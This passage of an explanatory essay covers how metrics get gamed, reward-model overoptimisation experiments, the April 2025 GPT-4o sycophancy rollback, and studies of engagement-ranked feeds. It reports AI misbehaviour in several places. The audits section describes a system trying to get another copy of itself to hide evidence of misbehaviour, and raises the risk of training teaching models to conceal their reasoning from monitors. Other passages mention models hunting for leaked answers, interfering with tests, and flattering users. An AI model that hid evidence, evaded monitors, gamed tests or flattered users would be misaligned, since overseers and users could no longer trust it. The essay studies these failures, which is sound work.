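Those who blame the metric can best reply that a good metric must anticipate how people will respond. On this view, the platform should have judged clicks by the benefit after creators had adapted, and strategic classification suggests how it might do so. This is good advice but hard to follow, because, as *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) points out, nobody can calculate the outcome in advance without knowing what the people involved want. The paper studies how to learn this from their reactions over repeated rounds. The platform could launch a new ranking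 in one country first, so that local creators had a reason to adapt, and compare the results with those elsewhere.

When creators respond to a metric, how good it is depends on how heavily the platform uses it. Clicks were a perfect metric at a weight of 0 and a terrible one at a weight of 1. It also depends on what creators can do. If a new tool doubled the effect of bait on clicks, a creator facing a weight of 0.25 would cut her time on quality from 8 hours to 5, although the platform had changed nothing. This supports the employee's colleague, who wants to use the metric less. But his advice to stay close to the current feed offers less protection here, because the videos can change while the ranking formula stays the same.

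### What the defences cost

Manheim thinks keeping a metric secret can stop people from exploiting it if they understand the goal, since they will then aim at the goal instead. If they don't understand it, the rewards will seem arbitrary. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy isn't a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can often infer a rule from its results. Video creators, for example, can look at which videos do well. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. In the model of Immorlica and colleagues, making bait harder to produce can lower the average quality of what people watch, because creators then use less bait and need less quality to make up for it. The researchers suggest that a more transparent metric might raise quality, though this needn't make viewers better off.

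Randomising a metric can give people the same incentives as using its average. If the platform tosses a coin after creators have made their videos, and gives clicks a weight of 0 or 0.5, a creator who wants the highest average score will spend 8 hours on quality, just as she would if the platform had published a weight of 0.25. The main advantage of randomising is that it saves work. An examiner who picks 3 topics out of 20 at random gives students a reason to study all 20, but has to mark only 3. Manheim notes that randomising can also help to evaluate a metric afterwards, and that people may find it unfair.

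Rotation means replacing the metric before people have learnt to exploit it, as schools do when they set new exam questions each year. Manheim expects a new source of data to hold off gaming for a while, but to fail in ways that are harder to foresee. Rotation also makes it harder to compare one year with the next. If creators take three months to learn how to exploit a metric and the platform replaces it every six, they will exploit each one for half the time it is in use. New questions also don't help much against general tricks. The models in Gui's tests looked for the answers even though they had never seen the problems.

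Audits check a sample of cases more closely and penalise cheating. If fake clicks are worth £100 to a creator and the platform catches 5% of those who buy them, the fine has to be more than £2,000 to deter someone who cares only about money. Fines that large make wrongful accusations serious. Suppose 500 of 10,000 creators buy fake clicks, and an audit of all 10,000 catches 90% of the cheats but also flags 2% of the honest creators. It will flag 450 cheats and 190 honest creators, so about 30% of the creators it flags will be innocent. Audits also can't deter creators from using cliffhangers, because cliffhangers don't break any rule.

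Training could teach AI systems to evade the audit. METR credits OpenAI with not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning, because doing so could have given the system a reason to conceal its intentions. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the system tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR therefore warns that it might worry more if later systems showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since they might only have become better at avoiding detection.

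## How trained reward models fail as optimisation increases

When a company's feed starts to serve its users worse, it is hard to tell how much of the decline comes from the metric and how much from the company optimising the metric harder. Researchers can separate the two with reward models by deliberately training better or worse ones, then optimising each by a measured amount.

### A large model in place of the goal

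Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern for most later experiments. They needed to know how good each answer really was, and asking people about so many answers would have cost too much. So they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) play the part of the goal. They called it the gold model. The experiment had four steps:

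1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions.
2. The gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these choices. These were the proxies.
4. They optimised the language model's answers against one proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

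One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters chose these answers as n increased.

| n | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

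The proxy selected the right answer at n = 10 but later scored the tornado answer higher. The gold model is also flawed, since it scores the pothole answer above the sponge answer. When the gold score falls in these experiments, the proxy's scores have diverged from a larger model's, which is not quite the same as people getting worse answers. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. Their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want.

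### The fitted curves

A single question gives erratic results, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the original language model and the optimised one, and let the original model's average gold score be 0. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

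Here α determines the early gains and β how quickly they erode, and both depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The other curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the divergence.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, which was a fairly demanding test. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure. It can't be right close to the start, where it would make the curve infinitely steep. The researchers kept it because the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

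Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to over-optimise them. At equal proxy scores, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### What moved the peak

Larger reward models gave higher peaks in true reward. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with reward model size while β fell smoothly, so a larger model helped mainly by slowing the loss of true reward as optimisation increased.

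More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't improve the gold score, whereas training once on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues tried language models of only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

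They also tested the usual restraint, a penalty on KL divergence. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not change the gold score. It only made the language model converge sooner, so it worked like early stopping. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

Developers can also collect fresh labels during training and build a new reward model from them. Suppose they cover the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and that α and β stay the same throughout. The formula for reinforcement learning then gives:

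k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term is the benefit of retraining. Going from one reward model to two adds as much benefit as going from two to four, so each extra model helps less. Gao and colleagues calculated this result rather than testing it experimentally, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) draws the same lesson from their calculation.

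### Which forms of the failure these are

Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients with the forms of Goodhart's law. They attribute the early gap between proxy and gold scores to regressional Goodhart. If error were normally distributed and this were the only form at work, the gold score would keep rising, so they think its fall is mostly due to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Causal Goodhart would look much like the regressional form in their data. They expected no adversarial Goodhart because their language models weren't capable enough.

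This is a reasonable reading of the curves, but nobody varied the forms separately. Errors with heavy tails, or errors that tend to be larger on bad answers, could also bend a curve downwards. Leaving out the adversarial form is also less safe now that AI systems search for leaked answers and interfere with tests. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might stop holding once systems could do this.

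### Why the goal rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues avoided the problem of the gold model by setting the true reward themselves in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees. They also offer a geometric explanation. They describe an AI system's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible descriptions form a shape with flat sides, and every reward is a direction across that shape.

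As a two-dimensional example, suppose a feed can fill up to 50 minutes of each user's day with x minutes of clips and y minutes of friends' posts. The metric is 2x + y, but the benefit is x + 2y. The company starts with 10 minutes of each and always moves in the direction that raises the metric fastest.

| | Clips | Friends' posts | Metric | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
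| Users run out of time | 30 | 20 | 80 | 70 |
| Maximum | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Until it reaches the limit, the company adds two minutes of clips for every minute of friends' posts, and benefit rises with the metric. After that, it can raise the metric only by replacing friends' posts with clips. Each minute it replaces adds one to the metric and subtracts one from the benefit. Neth's example of happiness and beauty has a similar reversal, but the proxy there leaves something out, whereas this metric includes both features and gives them the wrong weights.

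The goal doesn't always fall after the turn. If the benefit were 2x + 1.5y, replacing friends' posts with clips would still help. In the simulations, the true reward dropped from a peak in 19.3% of experiments, and drops were less common when the proxy and the true reward pointed in similar directions. The researchers generated the worlds and rewards at random, so this figure is weak evidence of how often real projects fail. It does show that over-optimisation is common but not inevitable, even when the metric is wrong.

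The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the company knows that the angle between the metric and the goal is at most θ. It should stop when:

gain in metric per unit of distance < sin θ × gain per unit when moving straight along the metric

In the example, θ is about 37 degrees and sin θ is 0.6. Moving straight along the metric raises it by 2.24 per unit of distance, so the threshold is 0.6 × 2.24, or 1.34. Moving along the limit raises the metric by only 0.71 per unit, which is below the threshold, so the company stops when it reaches the limit. This is the best point on its route. If the company knew that θ was below 18 degrees, it could continue under the rule, because every goal within that angle of the metric would still be rising.

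This rule prevented every drop in the simulations, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the world, because it stops as soon as any goal within the angle θ could start to fall, even if most would keep rising. Somebody also has to supply θ, and if they underestimate it, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly for cases where avoiding a drop is essential.

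### Asking several reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried to make the metric more conservative where it was likely to be wrong. They trained five reward models on the same data from different random starting points, then combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the scores.

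Suppose four of the five models score one answer 3 and the fifth scores it 9, while all five score another answer 3.5. The average favours the first answer, by 4.2 to 3.5, because of the one high score. The other two methods favour the second answer. Taking the lowest score gives 3 for the first answer and 3.5 for the second, and subtracting half the variance from the average gives 1.3 and 3.5.

The experiments followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of up to 1.3 billion. The researchers also ran versions with 25% of the comparisons mislabelled, to imitate disagreement between human labellers. In best-of-n with n up to 12,500, or about 8.4 nats, neither of the cautious methods over-optimised, but the average did when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30%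 with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

In reinforcement learning, combining a better metric with light restraint worked better than heavy restraint alone. The cautious methods only reduced over-optimisation on their own, but adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably worsening the answers. With a single reward model, the researchers had to raise the weight to 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, and this made the answers substantially worse.

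*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the fall in gold scores with another family of models. It reduced the fall with an ensemble built as a single reward model that gives three scores, which needs less compute than an ensemble of separate models.

Penalising differences between the scores of an ensemble's five reward models has an advantage over penalising every step away from the starting point, because an unfamiliar answer can avoid the penalty if all five models score it alike. But the models are trained on the same data and start from the same pretrained model. If they have all learnt to score longer answers higher, their scores will be similar and the penalty won't apply.

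### What a correlation can guarantee

*Correlated Proxies* approaches restraint through the correlation ρ between the proxy and the true reward under familiar behaviour. Suppose the company has rescaled its metric M and the goal G so that, among its usual feeds, each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then:

M = ρG + √(1 − ρ²)·E

where E is the part of the metric that is uncorrelated with the goal, on the same scale. Now let optimisation change the distribution of feeds from P to Q. The average of E under Q can't exceed the square root of the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average of (Q/P − 1)² over the usual feeds. Rearranging gives a guarantee:

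average G ≥ (average M − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²))/ρ

The table applies this to a metric with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.9. If the company picks at random from the top fraction q of feeds, χ² is 1/q − 1.

| Feeds the company picks from | Average M | Guaranteed average G |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| Top 5% | 2.06 | 0.18 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | −1.86 |

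The last row shows that a correlation of 0.9 no longer rules out harm when picking from the top 1%. Picking this way would still help if the error were normal and independent.

*Correlated Proxies* therefore recommends penalising chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence, and reports better results with it in four settings, including training a language model on human feedback. The two penalties differ most for rare outputs. In the earlier example of a language model that produced one-in-a-billion outputs 1% of the time, the KL divergence was tiny, but the chi-squared divergence would be about 100,000.

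### What newer experiments add

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly as √(log m), where m is the number of comparisons.

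Their theory explains why growth is so slow. A set of m comparisons involves at most 2m answers, so it can't identify an answer better than the best of them. If the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, that best answer is at most about σ√(2 log 2m) above average. A KL divergence of K nats imposes a similar limit of σ√(2K). The smaller limit applies, which suggests that developers should let K grow roughly as fast as log m. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log m), squaring the number of comparisons would raise it by 41%.

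The formula fitted well, but for the smallest proxy it was almost indistinguishable from growth in line with log m. The theory doesn't give an exact stopping point because it doesn't specify the constants. The tests involved selecting or reweighting existing answers, without training a language model or asking people.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories. Their reward models were generative, meaning they compared two stories and wrote a verdict. Some reasoned in writing first, while others answered immediately. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and had learnt to predict which of two stories received more votes on Reddit. In training, the language model wrote two stories, the reward model chose one, and the language model became more likely to write stories like the chosen one.

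On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the language models trained by the judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak score from the gold model. In three of the eight, the uncertainty range included no difference. In one case, training a judge for longer raised its agreement with the gold model from 79.2% to 82.3% but made it worse for training language models.

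With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the language model's Elo rating for stories, which reflects how often one version beats another, rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by the end of training. A judge of the same size with no training for the task produced a language model rated 542 at the same stage. The better metric led to a much higher peak but, after enough optimisation, a slightly worse result than the poor one.

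This makes it less likely that developers can choose a reward model by testing it on a fixed set of examples. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that equally accurate reward models hold up equally well as optimisation increases. Raychev and colleagues changed both how the judges were trained and whether they reasoned, so their results don't show that reasoning was the cause.

The choice of gold model matters here too, because it answered immediately, like the judges that did best, and belonged to the same model family. When another AI model compared the stories, it chose those from the immediate judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one setting with a high gold rating, 94% of the stories had the same opening line, which few readers would count as success.

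Newer models show the same basic curve, and larger reward models still have an advantage. In the stories experiment, judges larger than the language model still produced gains. Gao and colleagues found that the language model's size doesn't affect when the peak comes, but that result is less certain, because with a reasoning judge the largest language model peaked much earlier than the smaller ones. All these models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Developers now also train systems on rewards from automatic tests, which fail in ways these experiments don't cover.

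### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had no gold model to reveal this decline in quality. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

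The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thought this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

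The tests before release looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was a poor check on the new signal because both relied on whether users liked the answers. A model that had learnt to please people would do well on both. The testers' unease was the only evidence from a different source, and OpenAI gave it less weight than the figures.

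OpenAI restored an earlier version, said it would add tests for sycophancy, and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the figures looked good. It also planned trials with volunteers before some releases. These changes mostly improve the checks on the metric. OpenAI published no results at different levels of optimisation, so nobody outside the company can tell whether optimising less for the ratings would have been safe.

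### How far each remedy goes

We can use the best-of-n formula to roughly compare improving the metric with optimising less. Suppose α is 1 and a better reward model halves β from 0.25 to 0.125.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold score, original model | Gold score, better model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 16 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 36 | −3.00 | 1.50 |
| 64 | −8.00 | 0 |

The better reward model doubles the height of the peak and moves it from 4 nats to 16. A developer who optimises to 16 nats would gain nothing with the worse model, but would get the largest gain the better model allows by using that one. If the developer then goes on to 64 nats because the model is better, the gain disappears. Best-of-n offers some protection against this, because even reaching 16 nats takes about 24 million answers to each question. Reinforcement learning can go much further with a reasonable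 amount of computation.

Stopping at 4 nats avoids the fall with either model, but with the better one it forgoes a quarter of the possible gain. Restraint can sacrifice more than that. When Raychev and colleagues varied how strongly training held the language model to its starting point, the stories were best at the weakest setting and worst at the strongest. No setting they tried was weak enough to do harm, so within that range a cautious developer would have lost quality without preventing any harm.

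A good enough metric can sometimes prevent the fall in true performance, as most of the simulations by Karwowski and colleagues show. They also cite a proof that, trivial cases aside, no proxy is guaranteed to be unhackable. Both results can hold because the proof allows for any change in behaviour, while a particular training run may never make a harmful one. The proxy score keeps rising in either case, so a developer can't tell from it whether true performance is falling. To decide when to stop, she needs a second measure that covers the outputs optimisation produces as well as the ones she started with.

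## Does maximising engagement leave users worse off?

The reward-model experiments had a gold score to show when true performance began to fall. Nobody has a gold score for the people who use a social media feed. Researchers have instead compared feeds, changed what people see and paid people to stay away. Their results bear on three claims that critics of engagement often run together:

- Engagement is an imperfect metric of how much users benefit.
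- Raising engagement above its present level harms users.
- Maximising engagement without limit would harm users.

Someone can accept that engagement is an imperfect metric without accepting the other two claims, since nearly every useful metric is imperfect. A feed could also be harmless today even if an extreme version of it would be disastrous.

### The case for engagement

People tend to go back to what they value, so someone who has opened an app every evening for five years probably gets something from it. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe ranking by engagement as a way of optimising for revealed preferences, meaning what people's choices suggest they want. They also cite experiments at Twitter in which people spent more time on the platform when it ranked tweets by predicted engagement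 than when it showed the newest first.

Behaviour is also harder to fake than opinion. A user can easily say in a survey that she wants more documentaries, but watching one takes an hour. People misremember what they enjoyed, and some give whatever answer sounds respectable. This argument applies only to real users, since a creator can buy fake clicks.

Finally, behaviour produces far more data than surveys do. YouTube says its recommendation system learns from more than 80 billion signals a day, including clicks, viewing time and likes. If a company asks 10,000 people a day about one post each, and users publish a million posts a day, it will have no survey answers for at least 99% of them. It still has to rank them all, and it can usually predict from past behaviour who will watch what.

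A defender of engagement can admit that it doesn't exactly match benefit to users and still think it is the best metric available.

### From clicks to watch time

Engagement covers many kinds of behaviour, and platforms have changed which ones they favour. YouTube used to design its search results and suggestions to win views. It acknowledged in *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012) that it had stopped because this rewarded videos that attracted clicks, for instance with suggestive thumbnails, rather than videos that people went on to watch.

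Business Insider gives the example of a viewer looking for footage of a punch. He clicks on a video and finds a man talking about the punch instead, so he tries several more. The system counts every click as a success. Cristos Goodrow of YouTube said people who kept watching a video seemed to get more value from the site than people who had to keep clicking.

Watch time largely fixed this problem. If ten people click on a misleading video and each leaves after five seconds, it gets ten views but only 50 seconds of watch time. One person who watches a four-minute video to the end adds nearly five times as much. According to Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks*, views fell after the change, while the average time people spent on each video rose from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. This suggests viewers were abandoning fewer videos, although longer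 videos could also have raised the average.

The new metric also had faults. Chen's complaint about videos that were long for the sake of being long dates from this period. Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company thought watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. By then YouTube was planning to measure "quality watch time", but had not decided how the measure would work. YouTube now says its system aims to maximise "long-term viewer satisfaction", a goal that still needs a metric.

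In 2018, Facebook began prioritising "meaningful social interactions" to favour exchanges between people over passive viewing. But an angry argument in the comments is also an interaction, which may help explain reports from Surge AI and BuzzFeed's chief executive that the change boosted low-quality posts. Users may also have gained from hearing more from their friends, so these reports don't show whether the change left them worse off overall.

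Both companies gave up one behavioural metric because another seemed closer to what users valued. Their decisions support the claim that engagement is an imperfect measure of this, at least in the forms they abandoned. But neither change helps a platform recognise viewers who keep watching and later wish they had stopped.

### The impulsive self and the reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants its users to be happy but can see only how long they stay. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party guest who eats nearly all the crisps in front of her. Her host could conclude that she loves crisps and refill the bowl, when she was hoping that someone would take it away. Greed can't explain the model's results, because the model doesn't include it.

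Each user has a reflective self, whose wishes the model treats as what she really wants, and an impulsive self that reacts to whatever is on the screen. Four quantities determine how a visit goes:

- v is the average benefit she gets from an item while she still wants to be there.
- W is the benefit she would have got by spending that time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that her reflective self still wants more.
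- p is the probability that an item hooks her impulsive self, so that she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

Her reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that she gains nothing more from the feed, but impulse carries her through another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs her W. So on average:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

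net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p)

Her reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It knows how visits tend to turn out and stays away if the net benefit would be negative.

In the simplest interesting case, the platform can change only how moreish its content is. If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, she wants five items and gains one unit from each.

| Moreishness (p) | Items she wants | Items she watches on impulse | Session length | Net benefit |
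|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5 | none, because she stays away | 0 | 0 |

As the platform makes its content more moreish, sessions grow from 5 items to 10 and the user's benefit falls from 5 units to nothing. If the content becomes slightly more moreish still, she quits. The platform sees sessions grow steadily and then suddenly loses users, a loss it couldn't have predicted from session lengths. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the most engagement always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero, whatever the particular numbers.

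Longer sessions can also leave her better off. If the platform had instead raised q to 0.9 by finding content that held her reflective interest for longer, with no moreishness, she would again have watched 10 items, but with a net benefit of 10 units. Session length alone can't distinguish this feed from the one that brings her no net benefit.

### When the two come apart

Moreish content isn't always bad for people. Videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable, a case Kleinberg and colleagues consider. Suppose that v in the example rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. Her benefit climbs from 5 units to 6 as sessions grow from 5 items to 6. It then falls, reaching zero when sessions average about 13.6 items. In this example, a platform that avoided moreishness completely would leave her worse off than one that allowed some.

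In the model, the feed with the most engagement can be worse for users than the best feed for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. The second reason doesn't involve impulse. Someone who wants to fix a tap may watch a long series of instructional videos because she needs the answer, when a short series would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is nearly the best option for users. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

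This is a good explanation of how behaviour can mislead a well-meaning company, but it isn't evidence that any real platform harms its users. In the model, people foresee how their visits will turn out on average, so a feed can leave them worse off than a better feed would, but not worse off than no feed at all. Real people may misjudge what an app does to them, or stay on it because their friends do. Experiments are needed to find out whether maximising engagement on real feeds leaves users worse off.

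### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's engagement ranking in February 2023 with 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers separately retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

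| Users' ratings | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the writer expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The bottom row compares engagement most directly with what users said they wanted, and the results are mixed. Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets chosen for engagement to the newest ones. Those tweets made them a little happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. When the tweets were political, people liked the ones chosen for engagement less than the newest ones. The audit therefore supports the claim that engagement is an imperfect metric, most clearly for politics, but it gives no reason to think that users would be more satisfied overall with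 the newest tweets first.

The audit recorded only how people felt just after reading a tweet, not how they were a month later. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also couldn't detect any effect the ranking had already had on what people wrote or whom they followed, because that would have changed the newest tweets too.

Milli and colleagues then used the same ratings to construct a hypothetical ranking of the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, and it made readers happier. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it left out tweets from the opposing side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than the engagement ranking did, and about as much towards the other side. The two rankings did not differ significantly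 in their effect on readers' opinions of either side.

A user might reasonably be pleased with this selection, but whether it is an improvement depends on whether the goal is to benefit only her or also her political opponents. Milli and colleagues found that they could avoid much of the problem by choosing the less hostile tweet whenever a user's ratings were tied. This work was exploratory, though. Nobody used such a timeline, and the engagement ranking had picked about half of the available tweets.

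### Changing the feed

Field experiments can test whether a different feed changes people, not just how they rate individual posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, altered the feeds of X users for a week during the 2024 American election campaign. Their browser extension used a language model to find political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and opposition to working with it. The extension moved these posts far down the feeds of a random group in one experiment, with 727 people, and added more of them in the other, with 529 people.

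| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All these scales run from 0 to 100. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that the changes in warmth are about as large as three years of the national trend in feelings between the parties. But the estimates are uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The effects on anger and sadness had also faded by the final survey.

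The researchers found no significant effect on time spent, number of visits, likes or reposts. If that is right, two feeds can have the same engagement even though one makes people angrier and colder towards their opponents. But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they viewed and reposted 0.46%, compared with 4.96% and 0.74% in the control group. A fall of more than a third in reposts, if real, would matter to a platform.

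The experiment shows that hostile political posts do harm, at least for a while. It doesn't show that raising engagement does harm, because the researchers changed how hostile the feed was, not how strongly it was optimised for engagement. They also found that hostile posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts attracted more than non-political ones.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, came closer to testing the effect of engagement itself. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American X users to spend about seven weeks on either the platform's algorithmic feed or its chronological one. They analysed users who had started on the algorithmic feed separately from those who had started on the chronological one.

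Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised people's engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Their wellbeing was 0.03 standard deviations lower than that of people who stayed on the chronological feed, a difference that chance could easily explain. Their hostility towards the other party hardly changed. Switching in the other direction had no significant effect on wellbeing either. Gauthier and colleagues note that a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 also found no detectable change in political attitudes or polarisation when a chronological feed replaced the algorithm, even though users became less engaged.

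These null results don't contradict Piccardi and colleagues, who removed about 90% of one kind of post. Gauthier and colleagues changed the whole mix of posts, and the algorithm's feed contained more entertainment as well as more politics. The feed's good and bad effects on wellbeing may have roughly cancelled out.

Switching to the algorithm moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. This isn't clearly a harm to users, and it may not result from pursuing engagement, since a platform can favour some content for other reasons. But people who switched the algorithm off did not move back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because users keep following the activists the algorithm introduced to them, though the people who chose each feed beforehand may also have differed in other ways. The employee's colleague would respond to bad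 survey results by optimising less, but this finding suggests that returning to last year's ranking may not undo the effects on users.

### Leaving altogether

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, tested what happens when engagement is cut by asking people to stop using the platforms entirely. Before the 2020 American election, they recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The others received $25 to stay off it for only the first week, so that everyone experienced leaving. Afterwards, people reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

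The people who left Facebook for longer scored 0.060 standard deviations better than the others, and those who left Instagram for longer scored 0.041 better. The Facebook result is statistically solid. The Instagram result is significant by itself but not after correcting for the many outcomes the project tested. Both effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move the typical user from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd, about a fifth of the gain from the average psychological intervention, such as cognitive behavioural therapy. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram brought a larger gain of 0.111 standard deviations, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

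Several features of the experiment make it hard to say what the true effect of social media is.

People who gave up Facebook or Instagram mostly replaced it with other apps. Phone records show that those who gave up Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day but spent only about 9 fewer minutes on all their apps. Those who gave up Instagram didn't measurably reduce their total time. The experiment therefore mostly compares one platform with others, many of which also pursue engagement. If all these platforms do the same harm, it would hardly show up in the results.

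However, the sample may exaggerate the benefit of leaving. It included only people who would give up the platform for $25 a week, which excluded those who valued it most. Fewer than 1% of the users Meta invited completed the study, although the researchers weighted the results to resemble the wider population.

Under the model with two selves, nobody should gain from such an offer, apart from the money, because anyone who expects to lose from an app doesn't open it. The small improvement could mean that people misjudge what Facebook does to them, or that they judge correctly and accept a somewhat worse mood in exchange for news or contact with relatives. Three questions about feelings aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

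### Is the next minute harmful?

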